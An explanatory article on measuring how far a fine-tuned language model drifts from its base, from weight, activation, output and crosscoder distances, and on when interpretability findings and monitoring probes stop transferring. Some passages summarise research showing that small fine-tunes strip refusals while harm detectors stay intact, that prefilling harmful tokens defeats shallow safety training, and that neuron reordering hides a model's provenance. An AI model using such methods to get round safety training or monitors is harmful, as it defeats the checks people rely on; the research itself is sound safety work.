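# Measuring how far a fine-tuned model has moved from its base model, and when understanding of the base stops applying

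## What it means for understanding of a base model to carry over

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of short pieces (tokens) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few organisations can afford to train such a network from scratch, so most developers start from a base model and make a derivative by training it further on their own material or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these networks, usually examines one version of a model, while the public often uses another. If a researcher has worked out how a base model represents a concept or produces a behaviour, does the finding still hold in the derivative, and could anyone tell without repeating the work?

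Here, "base model" means whatever model the fine-tuned model started from. It may already be a chat model, trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a model that has had only pre-training, the long first phase of learning to predict text.

### How developers make derivatives

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, quantized or merged. Sharing only an architecture or code with another model is not enough.

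Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with the replies the developer wants, adjusting the weights to make those replies more probable. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) does something similar with far fewer trainable parameters. The developer freezes the original weight matrices and, for each one, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it as a correction. The rank, the inner dimension of that product, limits how complex the correction can be. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a human rater or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable.

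Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, "teacher" model. The student is a derivative of the base model only if it starts with the base model's weights. Pruning deletes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, and in its simplest form involves no training. Merging blends the weights of several models, so a merged model has no single base to measure its distance from.

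According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), the Hugging Face tag "finetune" covers full fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tag therefore doesn't show how far a model has moved from its base.

A fine-tuned model may not have moved far from its base. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect the changes from fine-tuning to be limited in scope because it typically uses far less computation than pre-training, which establishes general knowledge and general-purpose mechanisms. They also concede that there is no conclusive evidence for the common hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what is already there. Even limited changes can matter a great deal, since many of the behaviours that people want to understand enter a model during fine-tuning.

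### What researchers find inside a model

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, usually a few thousand numbers long. Each layer adds to this vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on that token alone. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and most findings about a model's internals are about activations.

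Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in a model's activation space. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used this to build a test for truthfulness in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which compares pre-trained models with their chat versions. They ran true and false statements through a model, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted the false average from the true one to get a direction *t*. For a new statement with activation *h*, the probability that the model represents it as true is *p* = σ(*h* · *t*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A simple classifier of this kind is called a probe.

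Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to pick the concept beforehand. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then inspect the dictionary entries, called latents, to find out which concepts they correspond to.

Neither tool shows whether the model uses the information, so researchers intervene on the model to find out. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced chat models' refusals to one direction. When they added this direction to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. In one case, it declined to describe the physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

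Interventions can also locate the parts of a model that its output depends on. In causal tracing, which Du and colleagues used, the researcher runs the model on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and stores the activations, then runs it on a false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"). Finally, the researcher reruns the false statement with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the true statement. If the model's output moves from "false" towards "true", that output depends on something at that layer and token position. A circuit is the set of components that together perform a task, along with the connections between them.

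### Four claims behind "it still applies"

Someone who maintains that all this "still applies" to a derivative may mean any of four things, and each calls for its own test.

The concept claim is that the derivative represents the same concepts as the base model. One can test this for the concept of truth by training a new probe on the derivative's activations. If the probe separates true statements from false ones, the derivative still represents truth, though possibly in a different part of activation space.

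The tool claim is stronger because it requires the old probe or dictionary to work on the derivative without retraining. A concept can survive while its direction rotates, in which case a newly trained probe succeeds where the old one fails. Reusing a base model's monitoring tools depends on this claim, which can be checked with a transfer test that applies the tool unchanged and measures how well it works.

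The cause claim is that the same components still produce the behaviour, which only interventions on the derivative can show. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested this for refusal in three model families. The pre-trained models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction governed refusal before and after chat training, so the training had apparently strengthened an existing mechanism. This did not appear to be true of LLaMA 1 7B, where removing the direction did not stop the pre-trained model from refusing. They tentatively suggest that the difference arose because LLaMA 1 is less capable, or because the other two models' pre-training data contained chat-style refusals. The same method therefore gave different results for chat training in different model families.

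The last claim, the conclusion claim, is that a statement about the base is also true of the derivative. An example is "This model refuses harmful requests, and does so through the refusal direction." This statement has a behavioural half and a mechanistic half, and either can be false of the derivative.

These claims cannot be ranked so that a higher one guarantees those below it. Suppose that a chat model refuses through a single direction, and that further training rotates the direction without weakening it. The general conclusion that a single direction controls refusal remains true, but the old steering vector stops working. Du and colleagues found something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B, where one direction governs refusal in the final chat version, but the direction taken from the pre-trained version has almost no effect on the chat version.

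### A model that recognises harm and stops refusing

The opposite case, in which the concept survives and the conclusion does not, is more worrying, and refusal is a well-documented example. When the base is a chat model that refuses harmful requests, "represents harm" and "refuses" are separate findings, even though the obvious explanation is that the model refuses because it represents the request as harmful.

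In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two in three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The researchers extracted a direction from each position and tested the effects of both. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left "No" in place, as expected if that direction promotes refusal without representing a judgement about the request.

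They then fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that had not appeared in training. The harmfulness score, which compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activations at each layer, hardly changed and still classified the requests as harmful. So the concept claim held, as did the tool claim for this detector, but the conclusion "this model refuses harmful requests" had become false.

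This training was designed to break refusal, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, obtained a similar result from harmless data. They trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10,000 everyday instructions from one of two public datasets, Alpaca or Dolly. Before training, an automated judge rated the model's answers harmful for 12.75% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests. The figure rose to 23.75% after training on Alpaca and to 79% after training on Dolly. Inside the model, harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate clusters.

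The evidence for that separation is a two-dimensional plot, which is weaker than an accuracy figure for a probe. The harmful prompts had also drifted slightly towards the harmless side, so a detector with a fixed cut-off might lose some accuracy even though the concept remained. The two papers also differ on what changed. Zhang and colleagues saw a large shift along a direction for compliance, beginning in the middle layers, whereas Zhao and colleagues report that the representation of refusal was about as stable as that of harmfulness. The two groups used different training data and defined their directions differently, so the results need not conflict, but the cause of the lost refusals is less certain than the loss itself.

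A researcher who checked only whether the derivative still represented harmfulness would have passed it and been wrong about what most users care about.

### Distance as indicator, validity as criterion

There are too many derivative models to test each one for every finding that matters. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its platform in 2025. In a later report quoted by Constellation Research, the company counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

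*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from IBM's, 13 are quantizations, and only two, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own. Raw totals therefore exaggerate the problem, because many entries are compressed copies that weren't meant to change the model's behavior. Even without those copies, there are far more models than interpretability researchers could examine. Training a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model can take 800 million tokens of text, and researchers must then interpret its latents and repeat the interventions.

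A distance between the base and fine-tuned models is appealing because it takes little compute and can stand in for the more demanding test of whether a finding about the base model still holds. But a threshold on distance ("below this value, treat the base model's findings as valid") is useful only if distance predicts validity. Establishing that requires a collection of model pairs for which someone has measured both the distance and whether the findings still hold.

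A threshold on distance from the base model can give false reassurance when the distance is small but a finding about the base no longer holds. It can also raise a false alarm when the distance is large but the finding still holds. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary re-study, while false reassurance may leave a monitor running on a model it no longer fits, so for safety purposes false reassurance should be treated as the worse error.

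Whether a finding about a base model still holds after fine-tuning depends on the finding as well as the two models, so a single distance between the models is not enough to determine it. Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness probe carried over between the pre-trained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but the refusal direction did not. Applying one threshold to one distance for that pair would classify both findings the same way, and so would be wrong about one of them. Either each kind of finding needs its own threshold, or the distance has to be measured on the inputs and directions on which the finding depends.

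Researchers have four main kinds of distance to choose from:

- Weight change: how much the weights themselves differ, relative to their size in the base model.
- Similarity of activations: how alike the two models' activations are when both process the same texts.
- Divergence of outputs: how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on the same texts.
- Shared crosscoder latents: what fraction of the entries serve both models in a crosscoder, a dictionary that researchers train on the two together.

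Measures of how far a fine-tuned model has moved from its base differ in what they require and what they can miss. Comparing weights requires only the two sets of weights. Comparing activations or outputs also requires texts to run through both models, and the choice of texts matters. A model that has changed mainly in how it answers harmful requests may look almost identical to its base on encyclopaedia articles. A crosscoder must be trained on both models' activations, which can take as much work as the new study of the fine-tuned model that it might replace.

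## How distance in weights, activations and outputs is computed

Three of the four measures, weight change, similarity of activations and divergence of outputs, each have a short formula. The formulas don't specify, for example, which layers to compare, which texts to run through the models or which tokens to average over. These choices can determine which of two fine-tuned models looks closer to the base.

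Suppose one layer of a base model multiplies a two-number input by the matrix W = [[3, 0], [0, 4]]. The first output is 3 times the first input and the second output is 4 times the second input, so the layer has two separate channels. Update A adds [[0.3, 0], [0, 0.4]], which makes both channels 10% stronger and keeps them separate. Update B adds [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]], which leaves the strengths unchanged but mixes the channels by adding half of the second input to the first output.

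### Weights

The usual size of a weight matrix is its Frobenius norm, or L2 norm: square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. For W this gives √(3² + 4²) = 5. The norm of the difference between the fine-tuned matrix W′ and the base matrix W is a distance, and dividing it by the base's norm gives the relative weight change:

‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

Update A has norm √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Update B has a single non-zero entry of 0.5, so its norm is also 0.5. Both are relative changes of 10%, so this measure does not distinguish between them.

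The ratio of weight change to base weight norm can be computed for each layer or once for the whole model, and the results may differ widely. Suppose one layer has norm 5 and another has norm 100. If fine-tuning changes the first by 5 and leaves the second alone, the ratios are 100% and 0% for the separate layers but about 5% for the two together. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) used the layer-by-layer ratio as an experimental control, rescaling each layer's update after every training step so that the ratio was 0.001 in every layer. Even with these equal relative changes in weights, the activations of later layers moved more than those of earlier layers in 10 of 12 cases with BERT, OPT and GPT-2 models.

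A cruder measure is the share of weights whose sign has flipped, which a computer can find by comparing one bit per weight. Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, to recommend products, and tracked both this share and the L2 norm of the difference from the starting weights. Both distances can be computed without any text. Across checkpoints from one training run, scores on language benchmarks tended to be lower where more signs had flipped. The share doesn't reflect how far a weight moves, however, so a change from 0.001 to −0.001 counts but a change from 0.1 to 10 doesn't. Neither A nor B flips a sign, so by this measure both are at distance zero from the base.

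Verma and colleagues had added tokens for product codes to the vocabulary, with randomly chosen starting weights. They left these weights out of the distance calculation because the base model had no corresponding weights to compare them with. Any developer who extends a model's vocabulary has to decide whether to do the same.

The rank of the difference separates the two updates. Update B has rank 1, so its whole effect lies along one direction, and update A has rank 2. In a real network, full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so the exact rank is almost always the maximum. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which mostly discounts directions in which the change is tiny. One version, the stable rank, divides the squared Frobenius norm by the square of the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. This gives 0.25 / 0.16 ≈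 1.56 for A and 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 for B. Billa cites work by Biderman and colleagues in which full fine-tuning produced updates with an effective rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA did. A LoRA adapter and a full fine-tune with equal relative weight change may therefore spread that change over very different numbers of directions.

All of these measures compare each weight with the weight in the same position in the other model. If someone reorders the neurons in a layer and adjusts the next layer to match, the network computes exactly the same function, but its weights are in different positions. Swapping the two output channels of W gives [[0, 4], [3, 0]], which is √50 ≈ 7.07 away from W, a relative change of 141%. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder neurons, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes reordering among the techniques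 that could hide where a stolen model came from.

### Activations

To compare activations, a researcher runs the same texts through both models and records one vector per text at a chosen layer. This produces two tables, X for the base model and Y for the fine-tuned model, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension. The researcher needs access to the internals of both models, which outsiders usually have only if the weights are open.

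In the example, the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) represent four texts. The base layer turns them into (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). Update A makes each of these vectors 10% longer. Update B leaves the first two unchanged and turns the others into (0.5, 4) and (−0.5, −4).

**Cosine similarity** compares the two vectors for one text by the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

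The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is 1 if they point the same way, whatever their lengths. Update A therefore scores 1 on every input. Update B scores 1 on the first two inputs and 0.992 on the others, an average of 0.996. The comparison makes sense only if each dimension plays the same role in both models. That is a reasonable assumption for a derivative model, because its training started from the base's weights, but further training could undermine it.

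A large component shared by all activations can also push the cosine towards 1. If each vector in the example had a constant third entry of 100, the average for update B would rise from 0.996 to 0.99999, even though the update would change the activations by the same amount. Centering the activations first, by subtracting the average activation from each row, removes this effect.

**Procrustes distance** allows for the possibility that the whole activation space has rotated. One looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings X as close as possible to Y and measures what remains. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, give it as

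d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*)

where the minimum is over all such Q and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The survey also describes a cosine version, which applies the best rotation and then averages the cosines row by row.

The raw Procrustes distance from the base is 0.71 for A and 0.42 for B. A's distance is larger because A lengthens the vectors, which no rotation can undo. Billa centers both tables and scales each to norm 1 before aligning them, so the distance runs from 0 to √2 ≈ 1.41. Measured this way, A is at distance 0 and B at 0.06. The better convention depends on the finding being checked, because a uniform stretch like A's leaves the direction of every concept unchanged but can disturb a detector with a fixed cut-off.

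**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** does without any matching of the two spaces. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited (2019)*, which proposed it for neural networks, starts from the similarity between every pair of texts within each model and then compares the two patterns. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment (2025)* describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables of pairwise similarities. For a linear measure of similarity, once every column of X and Y has mean zero, the formula simplifies to the one that *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks (2019)* used to compare recurrent networks:

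CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The example's columns already have mean zero. For update A, every entry of Y is 1.1 times the matching entry of X, the factor cancels, and CKA is exactly 1. For update B:

- XᵀX = [[18, 0], [0, 32]], with norm √1348 ≈ 36.72.
- YᵀY = [[18.5, 4], [4, 32]], with norm √1398.25 ≈ 37.39.
- XᵀY = [[18, 0], [4, 32]], with squared norm 1364.

CKA is therefore 1364 / 1372.9 ≈ 0.994. The leak between the channels is the 4 in the corner of XᵀY, which contributes only 16 of the 1364 after squaring.

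CKA does not change when either model's activations are rotated, reflected, uniformly scaled or shifted by a constant. If an update swapped the example's two output channels, CKA would still be 1, but a probe built to read the first channel would now read the second. A high CKA therefore cannot show that the base model's probes still work on the fine-tuned model.

### When CKA is high by chance

The standard estimate of CKA is high even for unrelated data when there are few texts and many dimensions. Tang and colleagues generated two independent sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 dimensions and obtained a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so both tables of pairwise similarities are large on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere. CKA is high because the two tables have this same shape, regardless of the data.

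Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score that random matrices get by chance. When both have *d* dimensions and *N* samples, it simplifies to

chance CKA ≈ d / (d + N + 1)

With 8,192 dimensions and 200 samples, the formula gives 0.976, which agrees with the simulation. With 4,096 dimensions, lowering the chance score to 0.05 would take about 78,000 samples. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the formula is only a guide to their chance score.

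A debiased estimator leaves out the diagonal, which lowered Tang and colleagues' score for random data from 0.976 to 0.001. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, so it can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared brain recordings with networks that classify images. When they shuffled the recordings so that responses no longer belonged to the right images, the uncorrected score hardly changed, and only the debiased score reflected the lost match.

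Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction for chance similarity that works with any similarity measure. It shuffles the rows of one table and recomputes the score many times to find what chance alone produces. Scores below a high percentile of the shuffled results become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that the maximum remains 1. They also warn against searching all pairs of layers and reporting the best match, because two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs and the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. The search is unnecessary for a derivative that has kept all of its layers, because layer 10 of one model corresponds to layer 10 of the other.

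For a base model and its derivative, the bias mostly makes the two look more similar than they are. Their activations are already similar, and a high chance score pushes the result even closer to 1.

Unrelated language models can score well above 0 even on debiased CKA. Tang and colleagues took seven pre-trained models, none derived from another, and compared their activations at the last token of 200 questions. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. With the same architectures and random weights, the average was 0.46, so training accounts for part of the similarity. In a second comparison at layer 18, base models and their own instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.80 and unrelated pairs averaged 0.65, but the two groups overlapped. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a separately trained model. A CKA of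 0.68 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score on the same texts.

### Outputs

KL divergence compares the probabilities, P and Q, that two models assign to the next token at one position in a text:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens *v*. The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it has no upper limit. Researchers average it over many positions and prompts to get one number for the two models. At each position, both models must be given the same preceding text. If each model continued its own reply, their contexts would differ, and the comparison would mix the effect of the context with the effect of the training.

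The order of P and Q matters. D(derivative ‖ base) gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the derivative, so it is large when some of those tokens are very unlikely under the base. D(base ‖ derivative) is large when tokens that are likely under the base have become very unlikely under the derivative. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation (2026)* uses the average of the two.

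In the example, the layer's two outputs can serve as scores (logits) for a vocabulary of two tokens. The softmax function turns scores *a* and *b* into probabilities by taking e^a / (e^a + e^b) for the first token and the remainder for the second. On the input (0, 1), the second token has a probability of 98.2% in the base, 98.8% after update A and 97.1% after update B. The KL divergences, in natural-log units, are:

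| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| D(derivative ‖ base), average over the four inputs | 0.00140 | 0.00153 |
| D(base ‖ derivative), average over the four inputs | 0.00155 | 0.00130 |
| Average of the two directions | 0.00147 | 0.00142 |
| D(derivative ‖ base) on the input (1, 1) alone | 0.00095 | 0.02796 |

B is further from the base when the derivative comes first, and A is further when the base comes first. The differences are small, but both updates are the same in the two rows.

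The last row is for a fifth input, which uses both channels at once. The base model is less certain on this input and gives the second token a probability of 73%. Update A raises this to 75%, and update B lowers it to 62% by adding to the first token's score. The divergence for B is about 29 times that for A. The four original inputs each used only one channel, so the results on them showed little about what happens when the channels compete.

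Top-k overlap, a simpler measure, is the share of the base's *k* most likely next tokens that are also among the derivative's *k* most likely. Some researchers may instead divide the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either list. With ten tokens from each model and eight in common, the first method gives 0.8 and the second gives 8/12 ≈ 0.67. Overlap does not depend on the probabilities themselves. In the example, the most likely token is the same in all three models on all five inputs, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1 for both updates.

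Finally, one can compare the models' whole replies by subtracting their benchmark scores or refusal rates. Klabunde and colleagues note that many output measures need only a model's inputs and outputs. Refusal rates need only the text of the replies, whereas KL divergence also requires probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide in full. A difference in rates is easy to interpret, but it depends on the prompts, the judge that scores the replies and the size of the test. With 330 prompts, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so small differences may be noise.

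### Averages and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured KL divergence at each token position. It compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position *k* of the answer, it computed D(chat ‖ base) with both models given the same first *k* − 1 tokens. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

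Their other experiments show that the large difference in refusal rates between the pre-trained and chat models came mainly from this difference at a handful of positions. The pre-trained Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, and the chat version to none. When the researchers made the pre-trained model start its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. As the researchers forced more tokens of a harmful answer into the start of the chat models' replies, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

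Minder and colleagues found the same concentration on ordinary conversations, using 512 user requests and the replies of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They skipped the first token of each reply, and the KL divergence was more than three times as high over tokens 2 to 10 as over the full replies. They measured it between the unaltered chat model and the chat model with the base model's activations inserted at layer 13, rather than directly between the chat and base models, so the figure leaves out changes that training made to the later layers.

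An average over full replies therefore depends on reply length. Suppose the divergence is 1.0 on each of the first ten tokens and 0.05 on every token after that. The average is 0.24 for replies of 50 tokens and 0.07 for replies of 400, so the same two models would pass a threshold of 0.1 on long replies and fail it on short ones.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment (2026)* offers an explanation for this pattern. Once a reply has begun, its earlier words largely determine what comes next, and a pre-trained model can already continue a refusal sensibly. Training has little to correct at these later positions, so the gradient is small and most learning happens near the start.

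This pattern depends on the training method, however. *ShallowDefend (2026)* describes a safety method in which the model assesses a request before committing to an answer. These models diverge sharply from the base at the first token and remain apart throughout the reply. The difference due to safety training itself, measured between versions with and without it, peaks around the point where the model states its decision. *SAVeR$^2$ (2026)*, which trains models to reason about safety, also reports a divergence that stays high over the whole reply, at least on safety prompts. Measuring only the first ten tokens would suit Qi and colleagues' models but miss much of the change in these.

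The effect of position on divergence can also be confused with the effect of word choice, because replies tend to open with the same few phrases. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* separates the two when comparing a model that receives an extra, hidden context with models that do not. For each frequent token, it subtracts the average divergence at the positions where the token occurs from the token's own average divergence. The difference is the part attributed to the token rather than its position.

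### Prompts, layers and tokens

The choice of prompts can hide a change completely. On the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), update B produces the same vectors as the base, so cosine, Procrustes distance, CKA and KL divergence all show no difference. Language models can show a partial version of this effect. In *SAVeR$^2$*, the KL divergence between the trained and base models was high on safety prompts and very low on general ones. The low value is encouraging for someone who wants to preserve general ability, but it would be misleading as evidence that a finding about the base model's refusals still holds. Klabunde and colleagues add that agreement on a set of inputs may mean only that the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

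Billa measured activations at seven depths and found that change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs. The final layer's share of the total change varied with the architecture and was 42% in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2. A score from the middle of GPT-2 would miss almost all of the change, and an average over the seven depths would dilute the change at the final layer. But a finding about a probe at layer 12 depends on what happened at layer 12, and a large change at the last layer may not affect it.

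The tokens also need to be chosen with care. Billa averaged the activations over all the tokens in each of 290 inputs, whereas Tang and colleagues used only the last token. Averaging gives a steadier measure but can hide a change that affects only a few positions. In chat models, such positions include the formatting tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Minder and colleagues supplied the chat model's own activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the divergence over the early part of the reply fell by about half. Position also mattered in work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness and refusal show up at different token positions.

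## How crosscoders count the features two models share

Weight change, similarity of activations and divergence of outputs each summarize the difference between two models as a number, which does not show which concepts changed. A crosscoder splits both models' activations into concepts, so a researcher can count the concepts the models share and inspect those found in only one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They used it to follow concepts through the layers of a single model and also tried it on pairs of models. They called the results for pairs very preliminary and said the method produced many features (their word for latents) that they did not understand.

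### Encoder, decoders and penalty

Take a pre-trained model and its chat version, the pair in most published examples. A researcher runs the same texts through both and records the two activations, h_base and h_chat, for every token at one layer. The encoder turns the two vectors into a single activation for each latent *j*:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

The vectors e and the constant b_j are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. On any token, most latents have an activation of 0. The two models share f_j, so a latent always has the same activation for both.

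The decoder, by contrast, has a separate direction for each model. It rebuilds each model's activation by adding up that model's directions, weighted by how strongly the latents fire (plus a constant, omitted here):

ĥ_base = Σ f_j · d_j,base  and  ĥ_chat = Σ f_j · d_j,chat

Suppose one latent represents requests for a summary and fires with strength 2 on some token. Its direction is (0.3, 0.4) in the base model, with length 0.5, and (0.9, 1.2) in the chat model, with length 1.5. It adds (0.6, 0.8) to the base reconstruction and (1.8, 2.4) to the chat reconstruction. Both models represent the concept, but the chat model does so three times as strongly.

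Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a sum of two terms. The reconstruction error is ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖². The sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, is

μ · Σ f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where μ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. In the example, the latent adds 2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 4, times μ.

Penalising the sum of the two directions' lengths produces latents exclusive to one model. The alternative is to treat the two directions as one long vector and penalise its length. Take a latent whose chat direction has length 1 and whose base direction has shrunk to 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the summed length by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005, so the joint penalty puts little pressure on training to remove it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later informal note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues,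 reports that the joint version does not produce exclusive latents.

### Base-only, shared and chat-only latents

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a latent's two directions:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent scores 0 if it has no direction in the chat model, 1 if it has none in the base model, and 0.5 if its two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues label a latent base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1.0. The summary latent scores 0.83, so it gets no label.

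These cut-offs are looser than the names suggest. At a score of 0.9, the base direction is still a fifth as long as the chat direction, and a shared latent's two directions may differ in length by up to a fifth. Other researchers divide the length in one model by the sum of the two lengths, which gives the summary latent 0.75 instead of 0.83. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use that scale and count a latent as exclusive only above 0.95 or below 0.05, where the shorter direction is at most about 5% as long as the other. Two papers can therefore report different numbers of exclusive latents for the same crosscoder.

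### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

The chat-only group is useful for studying a derivative because it should contain the concepts that further training added. Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) trained an L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and concluded that most of this group was an artefact of the L1 penalty. They identified two causes.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction needed to reconstruct the base model's activations. Consider a latent that always fires at the same strength. Let *a* be the size of the concept in one model's activations and *c* the size that the decoder reconstructs. The loss for that model is (a − c)² + μc, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. It is lowest at c = a − μ/2, or at c = 0 if *a* is below μ/2. With μ = 1, the decoder reconstructs a concept of size 3 in the chat model at size 2.5, but does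 not reconstruct the same concept at size 0.4 in the base model. The latent scores 1 even though the base model represents the concept, and the unreconstructed activation is added to the base model's reconstruction error.

Latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits a shared concept into model-specific latents, can happen because both models share a single activation for each latent. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction and use it in news articles, but only the base model also uses it in computer code, and only the chat model also uses it in replies to users. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for news, a base-only latent for code and a chat-only latent for replies. A dictionary with only two latents, one base-only (code and news) and one chat-only (replies and news), has the same loss. On a news article, a shared latent with activation α and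 two directions of length 1 adds 2α to the sparsity penalty, and two separate latents add α each. The concept then appears to be chat-only, although the base model uses it in news too.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents mostly fired in different contexts. So the models may encode some concepts in nearly the same way but use them in different contexts.

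### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling, which asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent can be found in the base model's activations. They take the latent's chat direction and look for the multiplier β_base that makes its contribution fit those activations best:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β · f_j · d_j,chat − h_base‖²

where the sum runs over many tokens. The same calculation on h_chat gives β_chat, and the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In a simplified case, β is the size of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the latent fires. If a concept has size 2 and is present in the chat model every time the latent fires, but in the base model only 30% of the time, β is 2 for the chat model and 0.6 for the base model,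 and ν is 0.3.

Two other versions of the ratio distinguish the causes. Fitting the latent to the reconstruction errors gives an error ratio, which is high after complete shrinkage. Fitting it to the reconstructions gives a reconstruction ratio, which is high after latent decoupling. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

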